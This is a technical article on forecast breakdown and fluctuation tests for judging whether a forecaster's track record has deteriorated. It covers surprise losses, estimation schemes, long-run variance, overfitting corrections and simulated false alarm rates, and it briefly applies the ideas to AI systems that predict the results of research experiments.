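# Forecast breakdown and fluctuation tests for monitoring a forecaster's track record

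## Track records, losses and the meaning of a forecast breakdown

Forecast breakdown tests and fluctuation tests are statistical methods for deciding whether a forecaster has become better or worse over time. They use a track record, which is a list of forecasts and their outcomes. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, introduced the breakdown test, which compares a forecasting model's new errors with its errors on the data used to fit it. A year later they published the fluctuation test, which tracks a forecaster's lead over a rival. Both tests come from macroeconomics, where models that had predicted growth or inflation well for years would often start to fail, but they also suit most records of dated predictions and measurable results in other subjects.

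*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) plots two sets of three-quarter-ahead forecasts of US economic growth against actual growth around the Great Recession of 2007–09. One set came from the Federal Reserve and the other from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated how far growth would fall. Anyone reviewing that record in early 2009 would have wanted to know whether the forecasters had been unlucky or whether something had changed, so that their earlier accuracy was no longer a guide to the next forecast. Large errors alone don't settle this, because growth is noisy and a forecaster who is exactly as good as before will still have a bad year now and then.

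### Scoring a forecast

A loss is a number that scores how bad one forecast was. Economists mostly use the squared error; for a yes-or-no prediction, the natural choice is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that the ranking of two forecasts usually depends on the loss function, and that macroeconomists use general-purpose ones because they rarely know how much an error harms the people who act on the forecast.

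A simple model might forecast that the next value in a series will equal the average of past values. If the series is 10, 13, 9, 11, 12, 12, 10, 15, 16, 16 and the model is fitted to the first five observations, it forecasts 11. Those five are the in-sample data, meaning the data used in the fit, and the squared errors on them are 1, 4, 4, 0 and 1, which average 2. The last five are out-of-sample, meaning they were not used in the fit. Forecasting 11 for each of them gives squared-error losses of 1, 1, 16, 25 and 25, which average 13.6.

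The surprise loss is the loss of one out-of-sample forecast minus the model's average in-sample loss. Here the surprise losses are −1, −1, 14, 23 and 23, with an average of 11.6. (A small positive average is normal even when nothing has changed, because fitting chooses whatever parameters make the in-sample loss smallest.)

All this assumed that the forecaster fitted the model once and left it alone. Many forecasters refit as data arrive, and the rule for which past data they use is the estimation scheme. A fixed scheme uses one initial block throughout. A rolling scheme uses the latest *m* observations, and a recursive scheme uses everything so far. For the tenth observation, which turned out to be 16, the choice makes a large difference:

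| Scheme | Observations in the fit | Forecast | Loss | Average in-sample loss | Surprise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 to 5 | 11 | 25 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
| Rolling, *m* = 5 | 5 to 9 | 13 | 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Recursive | 1 to 9 | 12 | 16 | 4.9 | 11.1 |

The rolling forecaster has a much smaller surprise loss, for two reasons. Its forecast has moved towards the new level of the series, as one would hope. But its estimation window also includes data from both sides of the jump, which worsens its in-sample fit and so raises the loss against which its forecasts are compared. The same model can therefore fail the test under one estimation scheme and pass it under another, so a finding of breakdown applies to the model and the scheme together.

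### From forecast failure to forecast breakdown

The older theory of economic forecasting gave little reason to expect forecast breakdowns, because it assumed that the model represents the economy well and that the structure of the economy stays much the same. Hendry and Clements (2001) explain in *Economic Forecasting* that, if both assumptions hold, the model that fits the past best also forecasts best, and the spread of its past errors is a good guide to the spread of its future ones. Experience contradicted this. In one comparison they cite, crude extrapolations that fitted the past badly forecast better than the Norwegian central bank's econometric system at horizons of up to four quarters, though the bank's system did better at twelve.

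In two books of the late 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry used the term "forecast failure" for a significant deterioration in forecasts relative to what people had anticipated, usually based on the model's past performance. In a later non-technical account, *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) give British examples, including the stagflation of the 1970s and the depth of the early-1990s recession, both of which forecasters missed. Clements and Hendry also distinguish forecast failure from forecasts that are merely poor. Some series are so volatile that nobody predicts them well, and a forecaster who has always predicted them badly hasn't failed in this sense.

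Comparing new forecast errors with a model's past fit is an old idea. The 2010 chapter by Clements and Hendry traces it to Gregory Chow in 1960, Carl Christ in 1966 and Hendry's own work in the 1970s, all of which compared the error variance estimated from past residuals with the squared errors of later forecasts. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi added a general definition and a test. A 2005 draft of their paper *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* defines a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance, judged by some loss function, that is significantly worse than the model's in-sample performance. If there is no breakdown, the surprise losses should average near zero. The test rejects the hypothesis of no breakdown when their average is too far above zero to be plausibly due to chance.

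This standard is deliberately modest. Giacomini and Rossi assume that most models are wrong and test only whether a model's performance stays consistent with its past, which they regard as the least one should require. A model with an average loss of 50 both in-sample and out-of-sample passes, even if it is useless.

The definition also compares averages, which Alessandro Casini objects to in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018). Casini imagines a method that forecasts well from the mid-1980s, does badly from 2007 to 2012 and then recovers. With half of the sample reserved for out-of-sample forecasts, the good years could dilute the bad ones so much that the test would detect no breakdown, even though any forecaster who had known about the bad spell would have reconsidered the method. Casini would count such a spell as a failure in its own right. That seems to better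 describe what users of forecasts care about, although the average is much easier to test.

### What "significantly" requires

The average surprise loss of 11.6 in the ten-number example looks bad, but it comes from only five forecasts, so it could be due to chance. A test sets a threshold for how large the average must be before we reject chance as a reasonable explanation. The test's size, or false alarm rate, is how often it rejects when nothing has changed, and the usual target is 5%. Its power is how often it rejects when something has changed. For a given test and record, a stricter threshold lowers both.

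Setting the threshold requires a standard error, which measures how much the average loss would vary by chance. If *n* losses are independent and each has variance $\gamma_0$, the standard error of their average is $\sqrt{\gamma_0/n}$. But forecast losses are seldom independent. Economic and financial series go through calm and turbulent spells, so large squared errors tend to follow large squared errors. Forecasts made several periods ahead also overlap, so three forecasts from successive quarters can all miss the same shock. Twenty losses from one turbulent spell therefore contain much less information than twenty independent ones, and this formula gives a standard error that is too small for them.

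The remedy is to replace $\gamma_0$ with the long-run variance, the variance that governs an average of serially correlated values:

$$\Omega = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \gamma_3 + \cdots)$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between losses *j* steps apart, and the standard error becomes roughly $\sqrt{\Omega/n}$. If the correlation between neighbouring losses is 0.5 and halves with each further step, $\Omega$ is three times $\gamma_0$, and the correct standard error is about 1.7 times the naive one. In a long record, a nominal 5% two-sided test that uses the naive standard error will reject about 26% of the time when nothing has changed.

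The true covariances are unknown, so the long-run variance has to be estimated from the data. Heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) estimators do this. The most common one, Newey–West, adds up the sample covariances up to a cut-off lag, giving less weight to those at longer lags. This helps less than many users suppose. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, simulated regression tests with 200 observations and a nominal size of 5%. With the textbook cut-off of five lags, the tests rejected a true hypothesis 11.4% of the time at a serial correlation of 0.5, and 18.0% of the time at 0.7. A cut-off of 19 lags, with matching critical values, lowered those rates to 7.9% and 10.8%. Longer cut-offs also make the variance estimate noisier, which reduces the tests' power. In one of their comparisons, a test with the cut-off as long as the whole sample lost up to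 23 percentage points of power relative to an ideal test that used the true variance, compared with 3 points for the textbook version.

A test reported at the 5% level may have a real false alarm rate of 10 or 15%. A barely significant result is less reliable the shorter and more clustered the record is.

### Other questions about the same record

A forecaster can also get worse relative to a competitor. The benchmark here is a simple rival, scored on the same items, that forecasts each value to be the same as the one before. Its losses on the last five observations of the example are 0, 4, 25, 1 and 0. The loss difference is the benchmark's loss minus the forecaster's, so positive values favour the forecaster. For the fixed-scheme forecaster, the differences are −1, 3, 9, −24 and −25. The forecaster had a lower total loss than the benchmark over the first three items but much higher losses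 on the last two. An average over all five would show only that the benchmark did better overall, whereas the fluctuation test is designed to detect changes in relative performance over time.

Rossi calls performance against a rival relative forecasting ability, and performance judged in isolation absolute forecasting ability. One can change without the other. In a crisis, every forecaster's losses may grow, so a forecaster can break down and still keep its lead. A forecaster can also lose its lead because a rival improves, even if its own forecasts are no worse than before. Forecasts of stock returns are a real example of a lost lead. Rossi cites work by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, who found that most models with a good past record, earned mainly during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did poorly against a forecast that used the historical average.

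Squaring the errors also removes their signs, which show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The fixed-scheme forecaster's errors, outcome minus forecast, were 1, −1, 4, 5 and 5, so its last three forecasts were all too low. Such bias can last for decades. Rossi's survey shows that both the Federal Reserve and the professional forecasters predicted too little US inflation between 1970 and 1980, and then too much for the following two decades. Over the whole period the two biases offset each other, so a test for average bias can miss both. Detecting them requires a test that examines parts of the record separately.

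### Testing once and monitoring

So far, the analyst has had a complete record of forecasts and outcomes and has run a single test on it. Someone who depends on a forecaster from week to week has to decide whether to raise an alarm now, with more results due next week. Rerunning the same test each time a result comes in doesn't work for this purpose.

Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) show in *Monitoring Structural Change* that a "one-shot" test, if repeated forever, signals a nonexistent break with probability one. Such a test controls the false alarm rate for a single look at a data set of fixed size, and every further look is another chance of a false alarm. The running average of the losses, measured in standard errors, fluctuates even when the forecaster is perfectly stable, and on a record that never ends it will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Chu and colleagues proposed two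 monitoring procedures that control the overall false alarm rate in large samples. One is called the fluctuation procedure, but it is different from the fluctuation test of 2010. A more recent tool is the e-process, a running measure of evidence that one can check at any time without inflating the false alarm rate.

Monitoring has its own drawback, detection delay, which is the number of forecasts between a real deterioration and the alarm. A threshold high enough to limit false alarms under indefinite checking also takes longer to cross when forecasts deteriorate. Testing only occasionally does not avoid the problem. An analyst who runs a one-shot test because the last few forecasts looked bad has already been monitoring informally, so the test's nominal 5% false-alarm rate no longer applies.

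### Predictions about experiments

An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that proposes, selects or runs experiments, builds up a track record of the same kind. Such systems can propose far more experiments than anyone can run. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model predict the result of each candidate, so that only the most promising would be run. Their 2,653 experimental records took 171,862 hours of computing on H100 chips, or about 65 hours per record. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a language model has the simpler task of predicting which of two research ideas will perform better before anyone tests them. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a correct one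 a loss of 0, the average loss is one minus the hit rate, the share of predictions that proved right.

Past experience can mislead forecasters here, much as it does in economics. Wang and colleagues describe predictions of how a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, would affect Nanochat, a small language-model training setup. A statistical method that looks up similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), because similar changes had mostly helped in other setups. The measured result was 0.036 worse than the starting point. Nanochat already used Muon, so the earlier gains were not available. A language model without access to past records predicted a worsening of 0.035. A single miss like this does not amount to a forecast breakdown, though a run of misses with the same cause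 would.

A language model that predicts an experiment's result from a description has no obvious in-sample loss to compare with its new losses. Economists have the same problem with survey forecasts, where, as Rossi notes, the model behind the numbers may be unknown. Clements and Hendry count a significant shortfall against either past fit or an earlier forecast record as failure, so the earlier record can serve as the benchmark. An automated researcher will usually have to be judged this way, so someone has to record its predictions before the results come in.

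## Testing whether new losses exceed the in-sample fit

The breakdown test divides the average surprise loss by an estimate of how much that average would vary by chance. This estimate is the hardest part to calculate, because the in-sample average is uncertain and a forecaster who refits the model reuses the same observations many times. Giacomini and Rossi derived the formulas in their December 2005 draft, which is also the source of the simulation results below. Anyone implementing the test should check the details against the 2009 article.

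### The procedure

Suppose that a record contains *T* observations, that the first fit uses *m* of them, and that each forecast looks $\tau$ periods ahead. This leaves $n = T - m - \tau + 1$ out-of-sample forecasts. With 200 quarters of data, a first fit on 100 of them and forecasts one quarter ahead, *n* is 100. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a loss function, an estimation scheme and a value of *m*.
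2. For each out-of-sample forecast, compute the surprise loss. Under a rolling or recursive scheme, recompute the average in-sample loss at every refit.
3. Average the *n* surprise losses to get $\overline{SL}$.
4. Multiply this average by $\sqrt{n}$ and divide by $\hat\sigma$, the estimated standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,\overline{SL}$:

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}$$

5. Reject the hypothesis of no breakdown at the 5% level if *t* is above 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

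The test is one-sided because most people don't mind if losses turn out lower than expected. Giacomini and Rossi mention an exception, an investor who uses forecasts of stock returns and decides how much risk to take partly from how precise the forecasts seem. If they turn out more precise than expected, the investor has held the wrong portfolio and given up some profit. It then makes sense to use a two-sided test, which rejects when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

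The analyst should settle the choices in step 1 before looking at the losses, and the choice of *m* matters most. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) points out that, under the fixed scheme, the breakdown test is a test for one change in the average loss at a known date, the split between the in-sample and out-of-sample data. An analyst who puts the split where the losses seem to jump has in effect tried many dates and kept the most striking one, so the threshold of 1.645 is too low.

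### The hypothesis and its assumptions

The null hypothesis refers to $\beta^*$, the parameter values that the model's estimates approach as data accumulate. It holds that a model with these parameters has an expected average surprise loss of zero for every *m* and *n*. This requires the expected loss to be the same in every period, so a bad spell in the middle of a record violates the hypothesis even when good years offset it. But the test statistic is an average and may fail to detect the bad spell, which was Casini's complaint.

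The test does not require the model to be correct. Suppose that inflation depends on both unemployment and oil prices, but a forecaster's model includes only unemployment. Leaving out oil prices increases the losses both in-sample and out-of-sample. As long as oil prices matter as much as before and are no more volatile, the increase is the same in both, so subtracting the in-sample loss from the out-of-sample loss removes it. For a misspecified model, $\beta^*$ is just the parameter value that is best by the criterion used to fit the model. If the test required a correct model, it would reject almost every economic model given enough data, and a rejection would be little evidence that anything had changed.

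A rejection also doesn't identify what changed. It need not mean that the model's parameters shifted, since Rossi stresses that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change.

The theory also assumes that observations far apart in time are nearly independent, which rules out series such as random walks, where the effect of a shock never fades. It does allow the predictors to behave differently in different periods, which many tests for structural breaks do not. The approximation treats *m* and *n* as large and of comparable size, so it is not designed for five new forecasts after a fit on 500 observations.

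Two of the technical conditions matter in practice. The proofs assume that the loss changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Squared error does, but a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit doesn't, because a tiny change in a parameter can turn a miss into a hit. Giacomini and Rossi say they assume smoothness for convenience and that the assumption can be relaxed. The losses also need slightly more than four finite moments, which means that extreme losses must be rare enough for the average of their fourth powers to converge. With squared-error loss, the forecast errors themselves need slightly more than eight finite moments. Daily stock returns probably have tails too heavy to meet this condition.

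### How the estimation scheme affects the variance

The average surprise loss is a weighted average of all the losses in the record, with negative weights on in-sample losses and positive weights on out-of-sample ones. The estimation scheme determines the weights. In the simplest case, the forecaster fits and evaluates the model with the same loss function, and the losses are stationary, meaning that the covariance between two losses depends on how far apart they are and not on their dates. The variance of $\sqrt{n}\,\overline{SL}$ is then the long-run variance $\Omega$ multiplied by a factor:

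| Scheme | Factor | Value when *m* = *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $1 + n/m$ | 2 |
| Rolling, *n* < *m* | $1 - \frac{1}{3}(n/m)^2$ | – |
| Rolling, *n* ≥ *m* | $2m/(3n)$ | 2/3 |
| Recursive | 1 | 1 |

The factor for the fixed scheme follows from ordinary sampling theory. The average surprise loss is the mean of the *n* new losses minus the mean of the *m* old losses. These means have variances $\Omega/n$ and $\Omega/m$, and multiplying their sum by *n* gives $\Omega(1 + n/m)$. The same arithmetic applies to comparing earlier and later parts of a track record, including the comparison of hit rates below.

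The old losses also limit what a fixed-scheme test can detect. The standard error of $\overline{SL}$ is $\sqrt{\Omega/n + \Omega/m}$, and more forecasts shrink only the $\Omega/n$ term. The $\Omega/m$ term, which reflects uncertainty about how good the model was to begin with, stays the same.

For the rolling scheme, the factor is smaller because most of the losses cancel. Suppose that each fit uses the latest three observations, and that the forecaster makes six one-step forecasts, of observations 4 to 9. Observation 4 enters once as a new loss, with weight 1. It is then part of the next three estimation windows, each time with weight −1/3, so its net weight is zero. (This ignores the small changes in the parameter estimates from one window to the next.) The full set of weights, for observations 1 to 9, is

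$$-\tfrac13,\; -\tfrac23,\; -1,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; \tfrac13,\; \tfrac23,\; 1.$$

In a long record, when nothing has changed, only the first *m* and last *m* observations contribute to the random variation in the rolling statistic. The squares of the weights at each end add up to about $m/3$, and dividing the total of $2m/3$ by *n* gives the factor in the table, which shrinks as the record grows. When *n* is three times *m*, the factor is 2/9, so $\hat\sigma$ is less than half of what it would be under a recursive scheme. This makes the rolling test sensitive to small average surprise losses, including ones unrelated to a breakdown.

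The weights are less simple under the recursive scheme. When *m* and *n* are equal and large, the first *m* observations contribute about 48% of the variance and the later ones about 52%. Other ratios of *n* to *m* give different shares, but the total variance is always $\Omega$. An analyst who uses a recursive scheme can therefore use a standard HAC estimate of the long-run variance of the out-of-sample losses without a correction factor.

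If the losses are not stationary, these factors do not hold, and Giacomini and Rossi give a more general estimator. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from every loss in the record, multiplies each result by its weight, and applies a HAC estimator to the weighted series. This takes more work than using a single factor and leads to more false alarms in the simulations below.

### When parameter estimation adds further terms

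So far the variance has come only from the losses. The parameter estimates are also random, because a slightly different sample would have given a slightly different model. In the most common case, this randomness adds nothing to the variance of the test statistic in large samples.

Least squares minimises the squared errors over the parameters. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a small error in the parameters hardly changes the expected squared error. The same holds whenever the forecaster uses one loss function for both fitting and evaluation. If the two loss functions differ, the slope of the evaluation loss at $\beta^*$ is generally not zero. For example, a forecaster might fit a model by least squares but evaluate it with a loss that penalises forecasts much more for being too low than for being too high.

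Even then, the effect may cancel. A surprise loss is a difference, and an error in the parameters shifts both the new loss and the in-sample average. If the expected slope is the same in every period, the two shifts are equal on average and the subtraction removes them. The extra terms are needed when the slope changes over time, which it may do if the average level of a predictor drifts. The variance estimate then becomes

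$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{T}{n}\left(V_{LL} + V_{hh} + 2V_{Lh}\right),$$

where $V_{LL}$ is the variance of the weighted losses, $V_{hh}$ is the variance due to parameter estimation, and $V_{Lh}$ is the covariance between the two. When estimation doesn't matter, only $V_{LL}$ remains. Giacomini and Rossi advise checking the condition case by case, since it depends on the model, the loss and the estimation method together.

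### Correcting for overfitting

A small error in the parameters hardly changes the expected loss, but in short samples the effect is large enough to cause false alarms, and it always increases the surprise losses.

Consider a linear model with *k* parameters, fitted by least squares to *m* observations whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The fit adapts to some of the noise in those observations, which lowers the expected in-sample loss to $\sigma^2(1 - k/m)$. The same adaptation makes forecasts of new observations worse, and raises their expected loss to about $\sigma^2(1 + k/m)$. The expected surprise loss is therefore

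$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{m}\right) - \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) = \frac{2\sigma^2 k}{m}$$

even though nothing has changed. In the ten-number example, the model had one parameter and five in-sample observations with an average squared error of 2. The usual unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$ is 2.5, so overfitting accounts for about 1.0 of the average surprise loss of 11.6.

The corrected test subtracts the expected effect from the numerator:

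$$t^c = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL} - c}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad c = 2\gamma\sigma^2 k.$$

For the fixed and rolling schemes, every fit uses *m* observations, so the average effect is $2\sigma^2k/m$. Multiplying the $1/m$ by $\sqrt{n}$ gives $\gamma = \sqrt{n}/m$. Under the recursive scheme, overfitting shrinks as the sample grows, and a forecast from a fit to *t* observations has an expected surprise loss of $2\sigma^2k/t$. The sum of $1/t$ from *m* to the end of the record is about $\ln(1 + n/m)$, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}/n$ gives $\gamma = \ln(1 + n/m)/\sqrt{n}$. For errors whose variance isn't constant, Giacomini and Rossi give a version of *c* that replaces $\sigma^2k$ with a quantity computed from the estimated variance of the parameters.

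Statisticians have long made a similar adjustment when choosing between models. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) penalises a model for each parameter, because a model with more parameters fits the past better whether or not it forecasts better. For a model fitted by least squares, the criterion adds $2k/m$ to the logarithm of the average in-sample loss. Undoing the logarithm multiplies the in-sample loss by $e^{2k/m}$, which is close to $1 + 2k/m$ when *k* is small relative to *m*. (The footnote in the 2005 draft has a stray "1 +" at this step, but its result is right.) Measuring each surprise loss against this penalised in-sample loss lowers the average surprise loss by about $2\sigma^2k/m$, the same reduction as in the corrected test.

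Casini simulates both an uncorrected and a corrected version of the statistic and credits both to the 2009 article, so the correction seems to have remained in the published version.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have two parameters, such as an intercept and a slope, with *m* = *n* = 100. The error variance is 1, the average surprise loss is 0.35 and the losses have a standard deviation of 1.9. (It would be 1.41 if the errors were normally distributed, so large misses are more common here.) The losses have no serial correlation, so the long-run variance is 1.9². The numerator, $\sqrt{n}\,\overline{SL}$, is 10 × 0.35 = 3.5.

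Under the fixed scheme, $\hat\sigma$ is $1.9 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.69$ and the statistic is 3.5/2.69 = 1.30. For the correction, $\gamma$ is 10/100 = 0.1, so *c* is 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.4 and the corrected statistic is 3.1/2.69 = 1.15. The same calculation for the other schemes gives:

| Scheme | $\hat\sigma$ | *t* | *c* | Corrected *t* | Above 1.645? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.69 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.15 | No |
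| Recursive | 1.90 | 1.84 | 0.28 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Rolling | 1.55 | 2.26 | 0.40 | 2.00 | Yes |

An average surprise loss of 0.35 is thus evidence of a breakdown only if the forecaster refits the model. Refitting reduces the chance variation in the average, so a given excess is harder to explain as luck. The comparison is a little artificial because one set of data would rarely produce the same average under all three schemes. A forecaster who refits usually adapts to a change and has smaller surprise losses after it.

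The recursive result is sensitive to serial correlation. If it tripled the long-run variance, as in the earlier illustration, every statistic in the table would shrink by a factor of about 1.7. The recursive statistic would fall to 0.98 and the rolling one to 1.15, and neither would be evidence of a forecast breakdown.

The number of parameters can matter just as much. With 20 parameters instead of two, *c* for the fixed scheme would be 4.0, which is larger than the numerator. An average surprise loss of 0.35 would then be slightly less than expected from overfitting alone.

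### False alarm rates in simulations

To find out how often the test rejects when nothing has changed, Giacomini and Rossi simulated data from a stable model and applied the test at a nominal size of 5%. Their equation resembles a Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment:

$$Y_t = 2.73 - 0.44\,u_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

The simulated forecaster knows the form of the equation, estimates its two parameters by least squares, and makes one-step forecasts. The test uses squared error as the loss. In the simplest design, the predictor *u* is random noise with a constant distribution, and the errors are independent with constant variance. Each result comes from 5,000 simulated records, so a rejection rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

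The rejection rates below, in percent, are for the test with the general variance estimator, before and after the overfitting correction:

| *m* | *n* | Fixed | Rolling | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 → 6.4 | 14.4 → 5.3 | 9.7 → 5.3 |
| 50 | 150 | 16.8 → 9.5 | 49.2 → 6.8 | 12.8 → 6.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.6 → 5.7 | 10.9 → 5.7 | 8.1 → 5.2 |
| 150 | 150 | 6.9 → 5.8 | 8.7 → 5.3 | 6.5 → 5.3 |

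With *m* = 50, the uncorrected test rejects far too often. The worst case is the rolling scheme with 150 forecasts, where it raises a false alarm almost half the time. By the formulas above, overfitting alone produces an average surprise loss of 0.08 with two parameters and 50 observations per fit, which becomes 0.98 when multiplied by $\sqrt{150}$. For normal errors with variance 1, $\hat\sigma$ should be about $1.41 \times \sqrt{2/9} = 0.67$. The statistic is therefore centred near 1.5 instead of zero, and should exceed 1.645 about 43% of the time. The simulated rate was 44.0% with the simpler variance estimator, which uses the factors for stationary losses. Under the rolling scheme, a longer record makes the problem worse because the bias in each surprise loss stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

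The correction removes most of the excess rejections and is very easy to apply. Giacomini and Rossi describe the uncorrected test as having good size once *m* and *n* are both at least 100. That seems too favorable, because the uncorrected rolling test with the general estimator still rejected 14.3% of the time at *m* = 100 and *n* = 150. There is little reason to report the uncorrected version for a model fitted by least squares.

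The simpler variance estimator gives lower rejection rates, and combined with the correction it often makes the test too cautious. With *m* = *n* = 100, the corrected rates were 3.0% for the fixed scheme, 3.6% for rolling and 3.1% for recursive. This is probably because squared errors are skewed. When the average out-of-sample loss is high by chance, a few very large losses are usually responsible, and these also inflate the estimated standard deviation. This lowers the statistic in the records where a false alarm was most likely.

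### An unstable predictor

In a second design, Giacomini and Rossi replaced the artificial predictor with the monthly US unemployment rate up to August 2005. They also let the error variance rise after a large shock. The relationship between the predictor and the outcome stayed constant, so a test for a change in that relationship should reject about 5% of the time.

For comparison, Giacomini and Rossi applied Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller's test for changes in a model's parameters. It rejected between 4.9% and 5.9% of the time in the simple design, but with real unemployment data it rejected in all 5,000 records at every sample size. According to Giacomini and Rossi, most structural break tests share this weakness because they cannot distinguish a change in the parameters from a change in how the predictor behaves. The breakdown test keeps the parameter estimates from the earlier data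 instead of re-estimating them on the later data. With *m* of 100 or more, its corrected version with the general estimator rejected between 2.8% and 8.8% of the time.

The breakdown test was less robust with a short estimation window. Under the fixed scheme with *m* = *n* = 50, the uncorrected test rejected 27.2% of the time and the corrected one 25.6%, so the correction barely helped. This may be because unemployment varied little during the estimation window. The last 100 months of the series begin in 1997, and unemployment stayed at or below about 5% for the first 50 of them, then later rose above 6%. A slope estimated over a narrow range is imprecise, and the resulting forecast errors grow as the predictor moves away from that range. The simple correction assumes that the predictors vary in the same way before and after the split, so it doesn't fully account for this growth. Such a model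 does forecast worse than its in-sample fit suggests, which its users might want to know, but the cause is a short sample rather than a change in the economy.

The abstract of the 2005 draft presents robustness to unstable predictors as one of the test's main advantages over earlier ones, but the abstract that Giacomini and Rossi published in 2009 doesn't mention it. The simulations still support this robustness fairly well for the rolling and recursive schemes. For a fixed model with a short estimation window, though, a rejection may only mean that a predictor has moved outside its earlier range.

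Neither design tests strongly clustered losses. Losses in the simple design have no serial correlation, and the variance estimator there used no lags, which was right, but an analyst with real data couldn't have known that. In the design with changing variance, the correlation between neighbouring losses is 0.25, and losses further apart are uncorrelated. Lazarus and colleagues found in simulations that tests with textbook HAC settings reject much too often at correlations of 0.5 and above. In a record with long turbulent spells, the breakdown test will probably raise more false alarms than these tables show, even after the correction for overfitting.

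## What sets off a breakdown test and what it misses

A forecasting model can fail the breakdown test because the relationship it describes has changed, because the data have become noisier, or because the model fitted the old data too closely. These causes call for different responses, but all three raise the average on which the test is based. Giacomini and Rossi separate how much each cause contributes, which also shows which changes the test is likely to miss.

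### Changed parameters, changed noise and overfitting

The separation is simplest for a linear model under the fixed scheme, with squared error as the loss. Suppose that the outcome is $Y_t = X_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t$, where $X_t$ contains *k* predictors and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Just after the in-sample period ends, the coefficients shift from $\beta$ to $\beta + d$ and the noise variance changes by $\Delta$. A forecaster who had learned $\beta$ exactly would go on forecasting $X_t'\beta$, with an error of $X_t'd + \varepsilon_t$. The expected square of this error is $d'Jd + \sigma^2 + \Delta$, where $J = E(X_tX_t')$ is the second-moment matrix of the predictors. Subtracting the old loss of $\sigma^2$ and adding the overfitting term from the previous section gives

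$$E(\overline{SL}) \approx \Delta + d'Jd + \frac{2\sigma^2k}{m}.$$

(The 2005 draft has a factor of one half in front of $d'Jd$. This is a slip. The half comes from a second-order expansion, but the second derivative of the squared error is $2J$, as the proof in the draft correctly has it, so the two cancel.)

The matrix *J* matters because the same change in a coefficient can have a large or small effect on forecast errors. In the simulated equation from the previous section, inflation falls by 0.44 points for each additional point of unemployment. Suppose unemployment averages 6% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the slope weakens to −0.34. If the intercept stays the same, forecasts are too low by about 0.6 points on average, and $d'Jd$ is 0.38. If the intercept falls by 0.6 at the same time, average inflation is unchanged and $d'Jd$ is only 0.02. With a noise variance of 1,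 the test has a reasonable chance of detecting the first change in a long record and almost no chance of detecting the second.

The breakdown test has trouble detecting small shifts because *d* enters as a square. For a model that forecasts the average, with a noise variance of 1 and *m* = *n* = 100, the mean has to shift by about 0.6 before the test rejects half the time. A direct comparison of the means before and after the split rejects as often with a shift of 0.28. The relative gap widens with more data. With 10,000 observations on each side, the breakdown test needs a shift of about 0.18 and the direct comparison needs 0.03.

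This happens for the same reason that parameter estimation was harmless earlier. When fitting and evaluation use the same loss function, the expected loss is flat around the best parameters. If the two loss functions differ, a small shift changes the expected loss in proportion to the shift's size, and the shift's direction determines whether the loss rises or falls.

This insensitivity is mostly reasonable for someone who only cares about squared errors, because a shift that hardly affects the losses matters little to them. A shift that coincides with a fall in noise variance is a harder case, because a negative $\Delta$ can offset the coefficient term, which is never negative. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.75 while the mean shifts by 0.5, the two effects cancel and the average surprise loss doesn't change. The volatility of many macroeconomic series fell sharply in the mid-1980s,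 so a model could have gone wrong then without the test detecting it.

### Parameter breaks without worse forecasts, and the reverse

Rossi warns against checking a forecasting model by testing whether its parameters have changed. Two of Rossi's small theoretical examples show the problem. Both concern an outcome that depends on the previous value of one predictor, $y_t = \beta_t x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and a forecaster who believes the outcome is unpredictable and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is then the noise variance plus $\beta_t^2$ times the variance of the predictor.

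The coefficient can change without making the forecasts worse. For example, if it doubles from 0.5 to 1 while the variance of the predictor falls from 4 to 1, and the noise variance stays at 1, a forecast of zero has an expected loss of 2 before and after. Such offsetting changes can even hide the fact that the outcome has become predictable. If the coefficient rises from 0 to 1 while the noise variance falls from 2 to 1, and the predictor has a variance of 1, the zero forecast's expected loss also stays at 2. A forecaster who used the predictor could now halve that loss, but a breakdown test can't detect the missed opportunity because it compares the forecaster only with its own past.

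In the other example, the predictor becomes more volatile but its coefficient stays the same. If the coefficient and the noise variance are both 1, raising the predictor's variance from 1 to 3 doubles the expected loss from 2 to 4, yet there is no coefficient change for a test to detect. The two examples show why Rossi calls parameter breaks neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast breakdown, and advises anyone interested in forecast performance to test it directly.

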